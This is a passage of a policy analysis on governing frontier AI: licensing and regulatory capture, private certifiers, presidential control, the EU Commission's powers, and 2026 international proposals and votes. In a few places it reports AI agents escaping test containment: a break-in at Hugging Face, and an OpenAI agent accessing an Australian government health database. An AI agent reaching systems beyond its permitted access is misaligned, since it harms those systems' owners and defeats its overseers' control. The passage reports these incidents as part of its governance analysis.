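The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Hashim and colleagues expect more scrutiny of the industry once Democrats take control in January, but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

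### Protection for the companies already on top

Tom Wheeler oversaw more than three million licences to use the airwaves when he ran the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017. He argues in *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024) that those licences came to protect the businesses that held them. Broadcasters persuaded the government to weaken or drop duties such as promoting a diversity of voices, while the licences kept competitors out. He expects AI licences to protect the largest developers in the same way.

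The comparison with radio licensing is imperfect because an AI regulator could license every developer that met its standard, much as states license every driver who passes the test. A radio licence has to exclude other stations, since two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place.

Fixed costs would still favour large companies. If meeting the standard cost $20 million a year, it would add 0.2% to the costs of a developer that spends $10 billion, but 10% to those of one that spends $200 million. Thomas replies that participation would cost little compared with the computing power needed to train a frontier model, and Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier. These replies should reassure start-ups with modest models more than a company about to cross the threshold, particularly if its established competitors helped to set it. Thomas would therefore have the government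 supervisor set the threshold.

Wheeler also points out that people can download and run capable open models without permission, just as pirate radio stations use the airwaves. He still wants a new federal agency with enforceable standards for the harm that AI causes, whether or not the developer is large enough to need a licence.

Regulatory capture could also begin before there is a regulator, because companies help to write the laws. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and suggested that it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are under existing law. This is a critic's reading of a discussion draft, but it is a good reason not to assume that a company that publicly supports regulation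 will support every strict rule.

### Slowness, politics and competing certifiers

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who according to Ziosi has since joined OpenAI, argues that a central regulator would be too slow for AI and that politicians could misuse it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), his paper, proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary and would protect developers from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. A developer that broke its certifier's rules would lose that protection, and the government could withdraw the authorisation of a certifier that ignored violations.

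Competition would give certifiers a reason to develop cheaper and better tests, but also a reason to be lenient. Ball relies on the threat of losing authorisation to prevent leniency, but a similar threat failed in Gujarat. Assigning certifiers to developers, as the experiment there did with auditors, would remove much of the competition Ball wants. Legal protection may also be a poor incentive for the most reckless companies, since they may be the least worried about lawsuits.

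The risk of political misuse of a national AI regulator grew in June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided in Trump v. Slaughter that the president can dismiss the heads of nearly all independent agencies. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, concludes that any federal AI regulator would answer to the White House. In September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." A president who controlled licensing could hold back a company that criticised the government, or demand changes to its models' output on politics.

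Thomas sees this as an argument for a FINRA-style body with board members the president could not dismiss. They would serve staggered terms of more than four years, so a new president could not quickly replace them. But the president would control the agency supervising the body, and that agency would still approve its rules and budget and could veto new board members. The board would therefore be more likely to delay a determined president than to stop one.

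The president can already pressure AI companies without a regulator, as the June export controls showed. Refusing to create an agency would leave that power in place, with no published criteria and little right of appeal. A law that required written reasons, deadlines and prompt court review might therefore reduce political misuse of that power, even if the regulator's head answered to the president.

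Gadinis would instead model AI oversight on accounting. An independent board would write a standard for AI developers, and auditors would check that each developer had followed it. The president could not dismiss the board's members because they would not be federal officials. But accounting standards are effective because American law requires listed companies to follow them and the SEC can punish those that do not. After Enron's collapse, Congress also created a separate board to inspect the auditors. Without similar legal support, an AI version would depend on developers agreeing to join.

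### Could an American body become the international one?

Hassabis hopes an American body would be a starting point for shared international standards. The United States has an advantage because most of the leading developers are based there and companies elsewhere want to sell to its customers. Under Thomas's design, an American cloud company could offer a foreign model only if the body had certified it.

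Other countries would have little say in those decisions. Thomas would deny foreign companies votes and board seats, partly because their staff could not get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests. That is reasonable for a national regulator but would hardly work for an international one. Writers at the Council on Foreign Relations expect governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* points out that it is also unclear why China would follow that body's standards.

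The American government does not seem to want the job either. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, said in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to Common Dreams. Kratsios also attended the December meeting that set the accord's deadlines. The administration might still welcome foreign companies obeying American rules, but it would probably not let foreign governments help write them.

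Accounting is a more encouraging example. Professional bodies founded an international standards committee in London in 1973. The SEC would not recognise the committee's rules until the committee changed, and in 2001 a full-time board replaced it, with members who had cut ties to their firms. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards, but the United States still uses its own. A private body can therefore gain international authority without a treaty, but this one took decades and first had to become independent of the industry.

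A more realistic aim for an American body is mutual recognition, which Google proposed in a policy paper. Each country would test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. Other countries would then rely on the American regulator roughly as they relied on the FAA to certify American aircraft before the 737 MAX crashes.

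## Authority over AI across borders

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to examine general-purpose AI models sold in the EU, restrict their sale and fine their developers, wherever the developers are based. It is probably the closest thing to an international AI regulator, although it cannot license anyone. Efforts that autumn to agree on a world body achieved much less. Leaders of 21 countries asked UN members to explore an international institution, the UN secretary-general asked for a framework with independent oversight, and a UN committee split 79 to 57 over a resolution on the UN's role in discussing AI. China has meanwhile promoted its own organisation. The Commission could become a regulator because 27 governments already shared a market, laws and a court, which a world agency would have to start without.

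### What the Commission can do

National authorities enforce much of the EU's AI Act, but the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and are built into other companies' products. The Act has stricter rules for models with "systemic risk" and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is in this group. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the dangers they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

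ControlAI would require a licence to train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, but the EU requires only a notification at that threshold. Suppose Brackwater, the invented developer from earlier sections, plans to sell its new model in Europe. Once it knows the model will pass the threshold, it has two weeks to tell the Commission. It does not have to wait for a reply before training or releasing the model.

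If the Commission later suspects a problem, it can take several steps:

- It can demand documents and information from Brackwater.
- If these do not settle whether Brackwater is complying, or if the model may pose a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Brackwater must give them access, which can include the source code.
- It can tell Brackwater to comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Brackwater can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding.
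- It can fine Brackwater up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of any larger turnover is more than €15 million. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of €1.2 billion, far more than California's law allows.

The Commission has none of the single agency's three powers in full. It cannot refuse permission to train a model. It can choose experts for its own evaluations, but it does not accredit the auditors that frontier developers may hire. It does not supply security software.

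The EU's power to take a model off the market works partly like a licence, because a company that loses access to the EU loses a lot of customers. But this power is most useful after release, when a model may already have done damage and a recall cannot remove downloaded copies of its weights.

### The inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

In the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which their agents reached outside systems during tests. These incidents are an early trial of these powers. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to a Euronews report cited by The Next Web. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

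The companies may have a good legal defence, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption puts the tests outside the Commission's authority. The exemption may well cover the unreleased model mainly behind the Hugging Face break-in.

The Commission could reply that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that the agents ended up in other people's computers. But the Act uses that phrase to mean deliberate trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents off the internet. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could link the incidents to models already on sale, or to weaknesses in how a company manages the risks of those models.

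OpenAI could also argue that the Commission cannot fine it for the Hugging Face break-in, because the break-in happened in July and the Commission could not enforce the duties for developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Those duties had applied since August 2025. The Commission could still investigate whether the company's present safeguards are adequate.

Even if the Commission wins every legal argument, it can only govern what the companies do to sell in Europe. It could keep an OpenAI model out of the EU, but it could not close a laboratory in California or stop a training run there. A company that cared more about finishing a powerful model than about European sales could accept the ban and keep developing the model.

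### The September call

The proposal for a world body that the most national leaders backed came on 21 September, the day before the UN General Assembly's general debate. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders and ministers from 20 countries, as well as Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The Dutch government published the statement a day later, and Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The leaders had left the statement open for others to sign.

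They asked companies to adopt safety procedures that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region access expertise. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI passes certain capability levels.

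An institution like this would be less powerful than the single agency. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into data centres or publishing a guide for national inspectors. The leaders did not ask for international licences or say who would make testing mandatory. They asked for independent evaluators to be "qualified" but did not propose anyone to accredit them.

The missing signatures are a bigger weakness. Stanciuc pointed out that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. The first two have the most advanced AI. Although Britain had not signed, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming presidency of the G20.

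On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The same day Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister and one of the signatories, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the United States and China took opposite positions at the meeting. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." But the two countries made a narrow deal on AI incidents at about that time.

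### More signatures for weaker promises

France, Japan and Britain did sign a later text, the Paris Declaration of 9 November. Nine governments and nine companies signed it, and five of those governments had also backed the September call. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but not Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories promised to develop common methods for evaluating frontier models, publish the findings that are safe to share, and warn one another about serious incidents. They dropped the idea of an international institution, and governments and companies would instead explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help". Developers would follow standards set or recognised by national authorities, and support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate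 to the risk".

The declaration is stronger than EU law in one respect, because developers promised to be able to shut down models during training and internal use, which the AI Act may not cover because of its research exemption. But the promise is voluntary, so a developer that broke it would not face a fine.

Two weeks later, UN secretary-general António Guterres went further at an AI safety summit in Barbados. He urged UN members to develop within a year a framework for managing AI's risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, as The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported.

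Guterres wanted independent oversight, but these accounts do not mention an agency that could license a developer or order it to stop. Either a committee that publishes a yearly review or a body with inspectors could meet his description. Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, 2026), so his successor will have to keep governments to the deadline.

Much of the summit was about access to AI rather than control of it. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips that would guarantee each country some computing power. Guterres also argued that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

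An agency could offer chips and training to countries that accept its licences, much like the bargain behind the IAEA.

### The vote of 79 to 57

On 25 November the UN announced that the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic development, had approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release. Russian news outlets reported 42 abstentions.

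The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian uses of AI in development. It also covers support for the UN's scientific panel and its global dialogue on AI governance, neither of which is a regulator. Kommersant (2026), a Russian newspaper, lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The full General Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

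Opponents gave several reasons:

- The United States thought that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before talks on the substance had begun.
- Britain complained that the text lacked consensus.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.

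Russia denied that the draft duplicated other work. Its deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western countries of using pretexts to delay decisions, particularly on sharing technology and development aid, according to the Russian state media report *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (Sputnik, 2026). Cuba argued that developing countries needed a real part in developing AI and setting its rules.

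This vote is an imperfect measure of support for an international regulator. Norway's prime minister heads the list of signatories to the September call, but Norway voted against the draft. Canada, Australia and several EU leaders had also signed the call. These governments were willing to explore a world institution but did not want this text. Some of the countries that voted for it may want technology and a say in the rules without wanting an international regulator.

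The numbers are still discouraging for a treaty. The 79 countries were 58% of those that voted for or against, but only 41% of the UN's 193 members. General Assembly resolutions like this one do not bind countries, so even the supporters did not agree to let anyone inspect or license their companies.

| Proposal | Supporters | What they asked for | New power to stop a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
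| September call | 21 countries and the European Commission | Mandatory testing, shared standards and a possible international institution | Not specified |
| Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | Common evaluation methods and incident reporting | None |
| Barbados call | Guterres | A framework with independent oversight within a year | Not specified |
| Russian draft | 79 countries in committee | A UN role in discussing civilian AI | None |

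### The case for one body

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of other international regimes to compare one central AI body with many separate ones. They found two main arguments for a central body, authority and efficiency. They weighed these against the risk that the institution would be slow and brittle, and the difficulty of getting many countries to accept strict rules.

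One argument for a central body is that it can carry more political weight than scattered ones. Cihon and colleagues give the example of the World Trade Organization, whose rules have made negotiators of environmental treaties wary of restricting trade. The European Commission's position also supports this argument, since OpenAI could probably ignore a complaint from Latvia or Ireland alone but would find it much harder to give up its customers in all 27 EU countries.

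Centralising the work created that power only because the member states had already agreed that EU law binds them and that EU courts settle disputes. If the UN set up an office with the same staff and written powers, a government could refuse to carry out its decisions, and a company could ignore the office as long as that government protected it.

A central body can also be more efficient, because countries do not each have to pay for the same work. One Commission evaluation of a frontier model can serve the whole EU, which requires fewer scarce experts and lets the developer answer one set of questions instead of 27. The UN vote also gives this argument some support. Zambia abstained because poorer countries lacked secure funding to take part properly in the next global dialogue. Governments that cannot afford to attend one set of talks will have even less influence if the talks are split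 among several bodies.

### Slow and hard to change

Negotiations with more parties tend to take longer. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%.

The EU was slow even though its 27 members regularly legislate together. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained its powers over general-purpose models more than five years later. The original proposal had no specific rules for these models because ChatGPT did not exist yet. The Commission has moved faster since then, but if it opens its investigations in December, that will still be five months after the break-in at Hugging Face.

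Guterres's one-year deadline is probably too short to create a licensing agency that the leading AI countries accept, though it is long enough for a statement of principles or an agreement among a few willing countries. Governments negotiated civil aviation's founding treaty in about a month, but they largely wanted the same thing, which was to fly to one another's countries, whereas in 2026 the United States rejects the whole idea of global AI governance.

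A licensing agency that makes rules slowly could still apply them quickly. It could decide urgent cases within hours if its founding treaty gave its director that power. If each suspension needed a vote of member states, a dangerous model could stay in use while they debated.

Cihon and colleagues use "brittleness" to mean that a central institution may be hard to repair once its design proves wrong. The AI Act has some protection against this, because the Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law. The July incident suggests that unreleased models can be among the most dangerous, but the Commission cannot remove the research exemption itself. The European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act.

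A world agency would be harder still to correct, because governments might need years to renegotiate its treaty and ratify the change. A bad design would also have wider consequences. If the European Commission wrongly clears a model, Britain or California can still step in, as other countries did with the Boeing 737 MAX, but perhaps no one could if a single agency did all the licensing.

### Many members or strict rules

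Finally, Cihon and colleagues object that a body often cannot have both many members and strict rules. Their example is the Paris climate agreement. Its negotiators expected the US Senate to reject binding obligations, so they let each country set its own target, which allowed the president to join without the Senate's approval.

The AI texts of 2026 follow a similar pattern. The leaders who signed the September call wanted mandatory testing and possibly a new institution, but none of them governed the United States or China. The Paris Declaration attracted France, Japan, Britain and two leading American developers, with promises qualified by phrases such as "as appropriate". The Russian draft won 79 votes by placing even fewer demands on developers, and it still divided the committee.

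The EU partly avoids this choice. It has strict rules and only 27 members, but its rules also apply to American companies that want to sell there. A group of countries with a large enough market could do the same without waiting for the United States or China. The signatories of the September call, which include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, could require the same tests before release and recognise one another's results.

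This would work best on companies that need foreign customers. It would have little effect on a developer that sold mainly to its own government, and it would affect training much less than sales. A group of buyers could therefore run something like the Commission's regime, but could not do everything a global licensing agency is supposed to do.

### China's organisation and the risk of two systems

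Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and Chinese officials suggested putting its headquarters there. A deputy foreign minister presented the idea to representatives of more than 30 countries, including Russia, South Africa, Qatar, South Korea and Germany. The proposal did not name any founding members, and attending did not make those countries members.

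The organisation China proposed would promote cooperation on AI, help poorer countries develop and use it, and bring countries' policies and technical standards closer together. China did not propose any regulatory powers for it, such as the power to license developers, accredit auditors, inspect data centres or impose fines.

It could still compete with a Western-led agency for members. A government that wants chips, training and cheap models may prefer an organisation that offers them to one that mainly offers tests and restrictions. The requests at the Barbados summit suggest that many governments share this preference. The organisation could also influence rules without any legal power, because a country that builds its public services on Chinese models will find it convenient to adopt the standards those models already meet.

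Suppose the organisation later began to certify models while a Western-led agency issued licences. If the agency suspended Brackwater's licence after a theft, Brackwater could apply to the organisation for a certificate. A country that belonged to both bodies would then have to decide whether Brackwater could keep selling there. If enough countries allowed it, Brackwater would lose little business from the suspension, and the agency would be under pressure to relax its rules.

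Cihon and colleagues call this kind of choice forum shopping and point out that it is sometimes useful. If one body is deadlocked or unfair, countries can make progress in another. A second body might also notice a danger the first missed. These benefits depend on the two bodies exchanging information and accepting some of each other's work.

A split into two bodies would harm accreditation less than licensing. The two bodies could agree on what makes an auditor competent, though they might still refuse to let each other's auditors see their most advanced models. Each side would probably insist on its own security software anyway.

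Incident reporting would be the easiest job to share. The United States and China have already made a limited deal on AI incidents, and each has reason to want to know quickly if an AI agent escapes from a laboratory in the other country. A warning reveals much less than an inspection, and either government can send one without accepting the other's licences.
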